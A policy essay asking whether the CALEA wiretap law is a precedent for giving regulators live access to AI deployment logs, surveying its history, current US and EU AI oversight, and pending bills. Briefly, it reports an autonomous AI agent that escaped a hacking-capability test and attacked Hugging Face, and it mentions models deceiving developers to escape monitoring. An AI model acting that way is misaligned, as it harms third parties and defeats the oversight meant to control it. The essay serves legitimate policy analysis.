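# CALEA as a precedent for giving regulators live access to AI deployment logs

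## What CALEA is, what AI deployment logs are, and what a precedent could show

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is a 1994 United States law that requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to a call as it happens. Companies that run AI services keep deployment logs, which record what people ask their systems and what the systems do in reply, and these logs are comparable to telephone traffic. The question is whether CALEA is a good precedent for making frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, give a regulator live access to those logs. Live access means seeing each entry as the service creates it, or within minutes, without requesting each one separately.

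CALEA shows that Congress can require private companies to design their systems to allow government access, and it provides three decades of evidence on the costs and dangers of doing so. It is a much weaker precedent for giving a regulator standing access to records of everyone's AI use, because Congress wrote it for police who already have an order against a particular person.

### Why Congress passed CALEA

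For most of the twentieth century, tapping a telephone took little skill. A call ran over one loop of wire from the first phone to the exchange and over another to the second phone. Anyone could listen by touching a wire from a speaker or recorder to that circuit, though the callers might notice a slight drop in volume (Hurwitz, 2017, *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*). The police did this at the local exchange with alligator clips or something similar (Landau, 2024, *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*).

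Before CALEA, the law required little of the phone companies. Title III of the 1968 crime control act allowed judges to issue wiretap orders, which permit interception, or acquiring the content of a named target's communications during transmission. The act did not mention any duty to help, and when a phone company refused to provide the FBI with lines for a tap, a federal appeals court sided with the company in 1970. Two months later, Congress added a duty of technical assistance. *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill that became CALEA, states that no court had ever decided whether companies also had to design their networks so as not to obstruct a tap. The issue had hardly come up, and when a tap ran into trouble, the police and the local phone monopoly settled it privately.

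Digital switches ended that arrangement. They turned voices into data and mixed many calls on one line, but Hurwitz argues that routing was the harder problem. The new switches carried instructions such as call forwarding on a separate signalling channel, which a tap on the customer's wire did not pick up. If a suspect pressed a speed-dial code, agents could not tell from the digits whom the suspect was calling. Wiretap law obliges agents to stop listening to irrelevant calls, so they might have to drop the call they wanted. Mobile phones made tapping harder still, because a phone moves from tower to tower during a call and only the network's switches track it. After the break-up of AT&T's monopoly, the FBI also had to deal with many companies instead of one.

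The FBI had worried about falling behind since the mid-1980s, according to *Advanced Communications Technologies Pose Wiretapping Challenges* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. In 1992 the FBI proposed "Digital Telephony", which would have given every provider of electronic communication services and every owner of a private office switchboard three years to build in the means of interception, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to do so. The proposal did not advance that year. Leahy (1992), in *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*, told the Senate that the issue was too complex to settle in the last days of the session, and entered into the record a critique by a coalition that included AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and the American Civil Liberties Union.

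The coalition's best argument was that it seemed cheaper to pay for access to the few lines to be tapped than to re-engineer all of them. State and federal courts had authorised 856 content wiretaps in 1991, in a country with more than 138 million telephone lines. The coalition also disputed the FBI's claim that it only wanted to preserve the status quo. Existing law applied to networks as they were already designed, and a power to dictate their design was new. No one in Congress would sponsor the bill, according to *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet* (Landau, 2005).

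One of the FBI's difficulties was proving that it had a problem. Its officials had told the *Washington Post* that they had not yet botched a criminal case for lack of a wiretap, and when a public-interest group sued for the list of impeded cases, the FBI released four pages with all the information blacked out. By the spring of 1994 it had more evidence. An informal survey of police agencies found 91 incidents, and a second round, after sceptics persisted, brought the total to 183. Hurwitz describes these as cases in which digital switching had interfered with a tap, but the committee's breakdown is more mixed. The largest group, 54, came from a shortage of ports on cellular systems, which is a capacity problem. Another 33 involved a failure to capture dialled digits along with the audio, and only 10 involved call forwarding. The committee received the details on condition that they stay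 secret, so outsiders could not check them.

GAO's *Electronic Surveillance* (1994), based on interviews with police, phone companies and manufacturers, reported that agencies could still carry out most court-approved wiretaps. But agencies also described delayed investigations and orders they had not pursued, and industry representatives described technologies, some already in use, that would be hard to tap. Congress therefore acted when agencies had lost only a modest amount of their ability to wiretap but could credibly expect to lose more.

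MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005) credits the second attempt's success to personal lobbying by Louis Freeh, the FBI's director. Landau's 2005 article puts more weight on changes to the bill. The final version covered only common carriers, companies that carry messages for the general public, instead of all electronic communication providers. It also dropped a clause that would have made phone companies decrypt their customers' calls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, came to support this version, which helped persuade the phone companies. Funding was another factor. Section 110 of the Act (47 U.S.C. 1009) authorised $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998, though this turned out to be well short of the cost.

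CALEA became law on 25 October 1994. Its central provision, section 103 (47 U.S.C. 1002), requires a carrier to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order or other lawful authorisation. Freeh testified that the police would get no more and no less access than before, and the House Judiciary Committee called the requirements "both a floor and a ceiling". The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* reports that the phone industry, privacy groups and the police agreed that the Act was not meant to enlarge surveillance powers. They soon disagreed about whether it had done so. *CALEA Background* (2010), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, accuses the FBI of using the Act to expand its reach, for instance by turning wireless phones into tracking devices.

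### One request through an AI service

Suppose someone signs in to a chatbot and asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The service links the request to the person's account and records the time and network address. It then assembles the prompt, the full text the model will process. The prompt includes the question, earlier turns of the conversation, any files the user attached, and standing instructions the operator wrote, which the user usually does not see.

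The model may answer directly, or it may first produce a tool call, a structured request to other software. Here that could be a search of a drug database. The result is added to the prompt and the model runs again. In an AI agent, a system that works through a long task with little supervision, this loop can repeat hundreds of times after a single instruction. At some point a safety classifier, typically a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous or forbidden material, scores the question, the answer or both. Depending on the score, the service delivers the answer, blocks it or flags the exchange for review, and then stores a record.

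| Part of the log | In this example | Nearest counterpart in a telephone tap |
|---|---|---|
| Account data | Email address, payment details, network address | The subscriber's name and number |
| Time and model version | When the user asked, and which model answered | The time and length of the call |
| Prompt and output | The question about the medicines, and the reply | The conversation |
| Tool calls | Search terms sent to the drug database, and what came back | Digits pressed after the call connects |
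| Safety flag | A score for self-harm or drug misuse | None |

The last row matters most. A telephone company carries calls without assessing them, whereas an AI company has often sorted its traffic by risk before any official asks to see it. A regulator could therefore ask for only the results of that sorting, an option the FBI never had with telephone calls.

Companies differ in how long they keep logs, and some agree with business customers not to keep the text at all. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer normally gets no log of their conversations.

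### Three meanings of "precedent"

Lawyers use "precedent" most strictly for binding authority, such as a ruling that lower courts must follow. By extension, people cite a statute as a precedent as though it had already settled the case at hand. CALEA does not settle any question about AI logs, because it binds telecommunications carriers, chiefly companies that transmit or switch communications for the public for a fee. It exempts "information services", a category that on its face describes chatbots fairly well.

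A 2016 dispute shows how easily people confuse one meaning with another, and how a law can be a useful model for answering a question it has no authority over. The FBI wanted Apple's help getting into the encrypted iPhone of one of the San Bernardino shooters, and Apple argued that CALEA exempted it from any duty to help. Hurwitz calls that reading "unequivocally wrong", since the Act has little if any bearing on data stored on a phone. Yet he builds his whole article on CALEA as a guide to how Congress might legislate on encryption.

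With the question of binding authority settled, two uses of CALEA remain to be examined. The first is as a legislative model, an example of Congress requiring private systems to be open to government access and of the terms it would accept. Its value for AI depends on whether Congress's reasons apply there as well as its wording. In 1994 the FBI was asking to keep a power that judges had supervised since 1968, and it could point to cases where that power was failing, whereas a regulator given live access to AI logs would gain a new power. Supporters of such access can fairly reply that the 1992 coalition said much the same about the FBI's proposal, and Congress legislated anyway. But Congress did so only after narrowing the duty from almost every business with a phone switch to common carriers.

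CALEA can also serve as evidence of what happens once the access exists, which is how Landau uses it. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had broken into American broadband companies and might have reached the systems that handle wiretap requests. Landau concluded that the breach "almost certainly" resulted from the Act. This kind of evidence applies wherever an AI mandate would repeat the same mechanism, such as a built-in point of access that an intruder could find, even if telephones and chatbots are not legally alike. Its weakness is that there is no second American telephone system, built without CALEA, for comparison.

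### Four distinctions behind the comparison

**Content and metadata.** Content is what people say to each other, and metadata is information about the exchange, such as who took part and when. CALEA's term for telephone metadata is "call-identifying information," which means data on the origin, direction, destination or termination of a communication. The Congressional Research Service explains that police need a court order for either, but a wiretap on content also requires probable cause to believe that someone is committing one of a list of specific crimes.

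Some entries in AI logs are hard to classify as either content or metadata. Prompts and outputs are content, and account names and times are metadata, but a safety flag that reads "self-harm" is a label that reveals the subject of the conversation. Tool calls are ambiguous in the same way as digits pressed during a phone call, which Landau notes may be a prescription number keyed in for a pharmacy, which is content, or another telephone number. Metadata can also be sensitive in bulk. In 1994 the House Judiciary Committee worried about how much the transactional records of online services revealed, and its bill stopped investigators from obtaining them with only a subpoena.

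**Live and stored data.** A telephone call left no record, so the police had to intercept it as it happened. An AI service usually makes a record that officials or litigants can request afterwards. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) discusses chatbot logs as stored material that parties to a lawsuit may seek within the limits of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on data that service providers hold. The coalition of 1992 thought that, for electronic mail, delayed searches of stored files made far more sense than real-time interception. A demand for live access to AI logs therefore needs its own justification, such as the chance to intervene before harm occurs.

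**Targeted and bulk access.** Section 103 of CALEA requires carriers to isolate a subscriber's communications "to the exclusion of any other communications". In 1991 there was about one content wiretap for every 160,000 telephone lines. With a live feed of all AI logs, officials would instead receive everything first and look for the troubling parts later. EFF, which considers chat logs among the most revealing records people create, accepts access under a warrant and urges AI companies to resist unlawful bulk requests. Some designs fall between targeted and bulk access, such as a feed of flagged entries with the names removed.

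**Police and regulators.** A police officer investigates a suspected crime, usually by a particular person. A regulator supervises companies, and would want the logs mainly to learn whether a developer's safeguards work. For that purpose it hardly matters who asked about the two medicines, though it would matter a great deal to the user if the regulator could pass the name to the police. CALEA gives a role to a civil regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, which can set technical standards if the industry's own are deficient and rules on whether a carrier can reasonably comply. The intercepted calls go to the agency with legal authority to tap the line, and the Commission does not need to hear any of them to perform its role.

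## What governments can demand from AI developers now, and the case for live access

Officials in the United States and the European Union can test some AI models before release, receive reports when something goes wrong, and demand documents from the companies. Neither the laws they use nor the main bills before Congress would give a regulator live access to deployment logs. Several researchers and advocates want oversight to continue after a model's release. A live feed could provide this, but their arguments mostly support something less than live access.

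### The case for continuous access

A safety test describes a model on the day of the test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do far more, but the company may have told nobody, because it judged each change too small to report.

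A model's abilities can also grow without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that developers can get more out of a model by letting it attempt a problem many times or reason for longer, and that tools and memory add still more. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24, a hundredth as many, in a model that uses more computation while running. The legal thresholds that identify the most powerful models count only training computation. But companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must reassess a model when its tools or the computation it uses while running change materially, although Kwon and Casper note that the company itself judges what is material.

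The problem is worse for agents because their risks depend on where people use them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a report to the European authorities can be accurate when the company files it and still miss the most important effects. It recommends "ongoing visibility" into how agents behave in practice. Deployment logs are the obvious place to look because they record what people did with the system rather than what testers thought to try.

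Regulators also rely mostly on what companies choose to tell them. California and New York receive confidential summaries of companies' risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find that neither state can independently check the summaries. The power to demand more information helps only if officials know what to ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the department could not send a request to a company it did not know was covered. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. The comparison is a good argument for continuous oversight but a weaker one for reading chat logs, which, unlike reactor data, contain private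 conversations.

Finally, some harms unfold faster than officials can get records through a legal demand, which can take days or weeks to answer. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model OpenAI had not yet released, and it had broken out of a test of the models' hacking ability. A live log of the agent's tool calls could, in principle, have shown the attack in time for someone to stop it.

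### What reports and targeted demands can do instead

Only the argument from speed requires live access. If a January assessment is out of date by March, a regulator could repeat the assessment more often or inspect stored logs at intervals. A right to see the underlying records, which will usually still exist a week later, would solve the problem of companies sending summaries nobody can check. Where a company does not keep the text, the law would need to require it to retain some of it, but that is a much smaller step than requiring a live feed.

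Live access speeds up a response only if someone is watching the logs and can act on them. The company already has the logs, the classifiers that score them and the means to switch the model off, so it can usually respond sooner than a regulator reading a copy. Live access would help most where a company was not watching, or where it found a problem and did not report it. Yet a company willing to hide an incident could also withhold entries from the feed. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI systems while they run and finds that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial use. Those fifteen are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates.

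The July attack is also an awkward example for supporters of a mandate like CALEA's, because it began in a company's internal test, which a feed of customers' conversations would not have included. Kwon and Casper are likewise writing about models that companies use internally. They observe that users, researchers, journalists and competitors all produce evidence about a released model, whereas internal use produces none that outsiders can see. Their case for continuous oversight is therefore strongest for employees' use of the most advanced models and weaker for the public's conversations, where the loss of privacy would be greatest.

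In June 2026, officials learned without a log feed that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Commerce Department imposed export controls after learning of the researchers' report, according to Roll Call. In the Hugging Face case, however, the outsider who raised the alarm was the victim.

A serious weakness of incident reports is that the deadline starts only when the company notices the incident. The report then describes the failure but not the weeks of ordinary use before it, and a regulator who has never seen ordinary use will struggle to recognise a warning sign. This is a good reason to let regulators inspect logs before anything has gone wrong, but it does not show that they need to see each entry within minutes.

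### What federal agencies can do now

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order directs several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), to design a voluntary testing framework with AI developers. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order sets no penalty for declining and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence. Because the government gets access before the public has used the model, there are no records of public use to hand over.

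The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the agreed terms cover anything that happens after a model is released.

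The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has its own agreements to evaluate models before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as participants.

Federal officials have also used harder methods, such as the June export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. If so, the government already has a good deal of power over deployment but no settled rule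 about what evidence it should have before using it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made the most visible use of compulsory demands. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it reportedly demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

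The FTC relied on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't need a new AI law. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The investigation suggests that targeted demands can cover a wide range of a company's records, but they are limited because officials must first suspect a problem and then wait for the company to reply.

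### What Congress is considering

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), introduced on 21 July 2026, would require testing before release. Providers would have to give an NSA centre access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, including its weights, configuration files, "runtimes" and software libraries. Runtimes here are the programs needed to run the model, not records of past runs, so the bill does not cover deployment logs.

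A provider that failed to give the NSA access would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide that access. If it did not, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's security guidance. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill would not require government approval, or even completed NSA tests, before a model's release. The bill's AI incident reporting system would be voluntary.

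The most detailed bill is the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, whose text is dated 22 July. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill sorts companies into three tiers and puts the heaviest duties on developers that have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

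The bill would require any frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The term covers the theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Large developers would also send a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from their internal use of AI.

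Each top-tier developer would have to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier would report to the department at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend the model at once. Under the bill, the government could therefore stop a model within hours, but the information it relied on might be three days old. A supporter of live access could fairly point to that gap, though shorter deadlines for the verifier would also narrow it.

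Other bills each address one part of the problem. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Moran also co-sponsored Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill, introduced days after OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order, according to Roll Call.

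In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that another bipartisan group announced a transparency bill on 24 September, which the FTC would enforce. None of these accounts mentions live access to logs, though the negotiators could still add it to their unpublished draft.

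All of these bills will lapse if they don't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their existing form before the session ended.

Leading AI companies have suggested supervising themselves through an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. King & Spalding reports that the AI version would oversee safety standards and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. Whether it would have access to logs is an open question, but FINRA routinely collects trading data, which suggests that such a body could one day ask for logs. Users might prefer to have a private body rather than a government agency read their conversations,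 but they might doubt that a body proposed by the industry would be strict with it.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in September and December 2025 respectively, both require large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must also send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper describe the main differences between the laws. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York requires developers to register with the state, while California protects employees who report dangers.

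According to CSIS, early versions of New York's bill required outside evaluation of AI models, and California's bill added the requirement partway through, but neither final law kept it. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires outside evaluation. CSIS concludes more generally that the most burdensome proposals have failed and those close to existing industry practice have become law. States that dropped a requirement for outside testing are unlikely to agree soon to a government feed of what users type.

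The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. This could prevent a state from requiring developers to report continuously on catastrophic risks.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only major law here that explicitly requires logs to be kept. Article 12, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Companies that use these systems must keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. High-risk systems are those with certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, so the rule doesn't cover ordinary chatbot conversations. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed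 postponing it.

Article 14 of the Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and to intervene or interrupt it where appropriate. *Agentic process evidence* stresses that keeping a log does not satisfy this duty. The people overseeing the system work for the company using it, so their oversight does not give regulators any access. Officials can obtain logs under Article 21, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to hand over the logs they control when a competent authority makes a reasoned request.

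The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and request access to the model itself to do so, when the information it has received is insufficient or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reported in March that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Providers would have at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings. Companies probably keep their logs on their hosting infrastructure, so inspectors might examine the systems that store them. But the rules concern enforcement cases and would not give the Commission a permanent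 connection to a company's systems.

### Reporting dangerous users

Nearly all of these reporting duties concern dangerous models. Reporting a dangerous user is different because it gives the police a person's name and words. The FRONTIER Act's 24-hour rule requires a developer to alert law enforcement to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only when the risk arises from a critical safety incident. The bill's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a user who described a plan to shoot one person would not trigger the rule.

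American law has one well-established duty that concerns users. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it.

A Canadian case in 2026 showed why some people want a wider duty. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content. It had considered telling the police at the time but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. The case supports requiring companies to report credible threats much more strongly than it supports a live feed, because OpenAI's own systems had found the account about eight months before the attack and the company did not pass the information on.

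### How close any of this comes to live access

| Measure | Status | What officials can get, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026, voluntary | The model, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None |
| FTC subpoenas | Confirmed October 2026 | Documents and testimony, on demand | Court order to comply |
| Secure AI Act | Bill, July 2026 | The model and its software, 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day |
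| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | Incident reports within 72 hours, summaries every three months, verifiers' reports every six months or sooner | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, quarterly summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, quarterly summaries | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
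| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Information and access to the model, on request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Of the American bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to live access. It would give a verifier "timely access upon request" to the records and systems reasonably necessary for its assessments, and it provides for "ongoing monitoring", so the verifier could plausibly ask for a continuing connection to a company's logs. But the bill does not require such a connection, and the verifier would be a private organisation that the developer chooses and hires.

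The government could still end up with some users' conversations. The Commerce Department and the Attorney General could each request the verifier's unredacted report and its supporting materials, which might include samples from the logs. The bill lets the developer remove personal information from the public version of the report but has no matching provision for the government's copy. Since the Attorney General is the country's chief prosecutor, material collected to check a company's safeguards could reach people who investigate crimes. A law providing live access would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

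Published proposals outside Congress go further towards continuous oversight. Kwon and Casper list several options without endorsing any, including auditable company records that regulators inspect periodically and automated monitoring tools that run alongside the AI system. The monitoring tools come closest to live access of anything in these proposals, but Kwon and Casper do not specify whether a regulator would receive what the tools detect.

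ARI wants a dedicated team of government examiners to assess each major developer continuously, modelled on the teams the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Developers would also file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and would report any major change within four business days. The examiners would test models and inspect safety practices throughout a model's life, but the plan does not include a live feed of users' conversations.

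## Which companies CALEA covers and why AI services fall outside it

On almost any reading of CALEA, its exemption for information services covers a company that answers prompts with a model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an AI service that makes telephone calls. The exemption is also less secure than it appears. In 1994 the FBI's director told Congress that the Act would not reach the internet, but in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied it to broadband companies without a new vote in Congress.

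### The definitions

Section 102 of CALEA (47 U.S.C. 1001) defines a telecommunications carrier as anyone who transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire". Switching means directing a message to its destination. The definition also explicitly includes mobile phone companies.

CALEA also lets the FCC treat another company as a carrier if it finds that the company provides switching or transmission, that this service replaces a "substantial portion" of what the local telephone network does, and that doing so is in the public interest.

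The reach of this clause depends on the word "substantial". The House Judiciary Committee read it as requiring a service to have replaced the local telephone for a substantial portion of the public within a state. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) adopted a looser test, under which a service qualifies if it replaces any significant function that a single subscriber used to get from the telephone line. A new service could therefore qualify with very few customers, whereas the committee's reading would prevent the FCC from acting until the service became popular.

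An information service offers the means of "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information via telecommunications". The definition lists file storage, electronic publishing and messaging software as examples. The committee named Lotus Notes and Microsoft Exchange, two office programs of the time, as "examples and precursors", and wrote that it wanted the definition to anticipate "the rapid development of advanced software".

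Two limits on the exemption matter for AI. A company is exempt only "insofar as" it provides information services, so the same company can be a carrier for some services and exempt for others. For example, the committee explained that the Act covers sending a caller to a voicemail box but not storing the message. The exemption also removes only the duty to design systems that can be tapped. Courts can still order a wiretap on an information service, and its owner must cooperate as far as the system allows.

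### A chatbot

A chatbot user writes to the company's own computers, where a model composes the reply, so the company is not carrying messages between its customers. Composing the reply is "generating" information. When the user uploads a contract and asks for a summary or a translation, the model is "transforming" it. Every request involves "processing", and a service that searches the web or keeps past conversations is also "retrieving" or "storing" information.

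To fall under the Act, a chatbot would have to replace part of what the local telephone line did. According to the FCC, people mainly used that line in 1994 to make calls and to reach other services, including the internet. A chatbot provides neither function, since people must already be connected to reach it. This would keep it outside the Act even if it met the switching requirement. It arguably could, because the FCC's broad idea of switching includes routers and other equipment that directs packets of data, and every large AI service uses such equipment to send prompts to the right machine.

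The user's broadband company is a carrier under CALEA, so it must be able to tap the user's connection under a court order. The tap would reveal little of a chatbot conversation, because the browser and the AI service normally encrypt their traffic. Under section 103 of CALEA, as codified in the U.S. Code, a carrier has to decrypt a message only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Agents could learn that a suspect had contacted the service, and when, but would have to get the conversation itself from the AI company.

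### A model reached through a programming interface

Many businesses use AI models without showing their customers a chatbot. Their software sends text to a developer's model and receives an answer through a programming interface, a set of commands one program uses to call on another. A pharmacy's app might use a model this way to turn a doctor's note into plain instructions, and the developer may not know who the pharmacy's customers are. The developer is selling "processing" and "transforming" to another company, so it resembles a common carrier even less than a chatbot provider does.

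The exception is a developer whose customer is a telephone company. The definition of information services excludes a carrier's "internal management, control, or operation" of its own network, so a carrier that used a model to route calls would still have to keep those calls tappable. The model's developer might then count as a provider of "telecommunications support services", which include software a carrier uses for switching. Section 106 (47 U.S.C. 1005) requires such providers to supply, at a reasonable charge, the features a carrier needs to comply. That duty would apply to the routing software but not to the developer's other customers.

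### A voice agent that places telephone calls

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to call a restaurant and book a table. Software turns the restaurant's speech into text, a model composes each reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. The AI firm hires a telephone or internet-calling company to carry the call. That company is probably already a carrier under CALEA, but it is unclear whether the AI firm is one too.

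The FCC's 2005 order covers "interconnected" internet telephony, meaning services that meet four conditions. The service must allow two-way voice conversation in real time, require a broadband connection at the user's end, require equipment that works with internet protocols, and let users both receive calls from and make calls to the ordinary telephone network. A provider is still covered if it hires another company to connect its service to that network.

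An AI assistant that only makes outgoing calls fails the last condition. When the FCC issued the order, it also asked in a separate notice whether CALEA should apply to internet telephony that is not interconnected, so it clearly regarded such services as outside the new rule. An AI receptionist with its own telephone number comes closer to being covered, because it answers calls, rings people back and may connect a caller to a member of staff, as a switch does.

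The AI firm could reply that it uses the telephone network but does not provide it, just as a human secretary who books tables by phone is not a telephone company. The user who asked for the booking also never speaks to the restaurant. This is a good argument for an assistant that only places calls. It is weaker for an AI receptionist, because the FCC held that Congress wanted to cover any service that gives consumers what seem to be ordinary voice calls, whatever the underlying technology.

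Even if a firm lost this argument, the words "insofar as" would limit the Act to the call's audio and the phone numbers involved. The user's typed instructions, the model's reasoning and its searches of the restaurant's website would still be part of an information service, and they make up most of what a regulator would want from a deployment log.

### How the Act reached the internet

Landau recalls that FBI director Louis Freeh was very clear in 1994 that the law applied only to telephony. A 2004 blog post, *Slowly I turned, step by step*, repeats an exchange from a column by the journalist Declan McCullagh. Senator Larry Pressler asked whether the FBI was looking for "strictly telephone", and Freeh said that was his understanding.

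At a joint hearing in August 1994, Freeh acknowledged that exempting information services might leave some areas open to criminals. He said he expected Congress to reconsider the exemption if events showed the need. These statements come from EFF's account of the hearing, which Farber (1994) circulated in *Summary of 8/11 DT Hearing*.

In March 2004 the FBI instead joined the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration in asking the FCC to declare that CALEA already covered broadband and internet telephony. In 1994 people usually reached the internet by dialling up over a telephone line, which a carrier had to be able to tap. But the Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance in the Digital Age* (2004), testimony to a House subcommittee, cited a report that more American households now connected by broadband than by dial-up.

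In August 2005 the FCC agreed, using the replacement clause for the first time. It reasoned that internet telephony replaced the telephone for making calls, and that broadband replaced it for connecting to the internet. Providers of both services had 18 months from November 2005 to comply.

The House committee's report partly supports this. It lists internet service providers among the exempt companies, but it also states that the Act covers the transmission of an email to the company that stores it. The FCC relied on that distinction to separate the broadband connection from the services that run over it. It followed less closely the committee's general instruction to interpret the Act's requirements narrowly. The FCC read the exemption narrowly instead, on the principle that doubts about a statute should favour the general rule over its exceptions.

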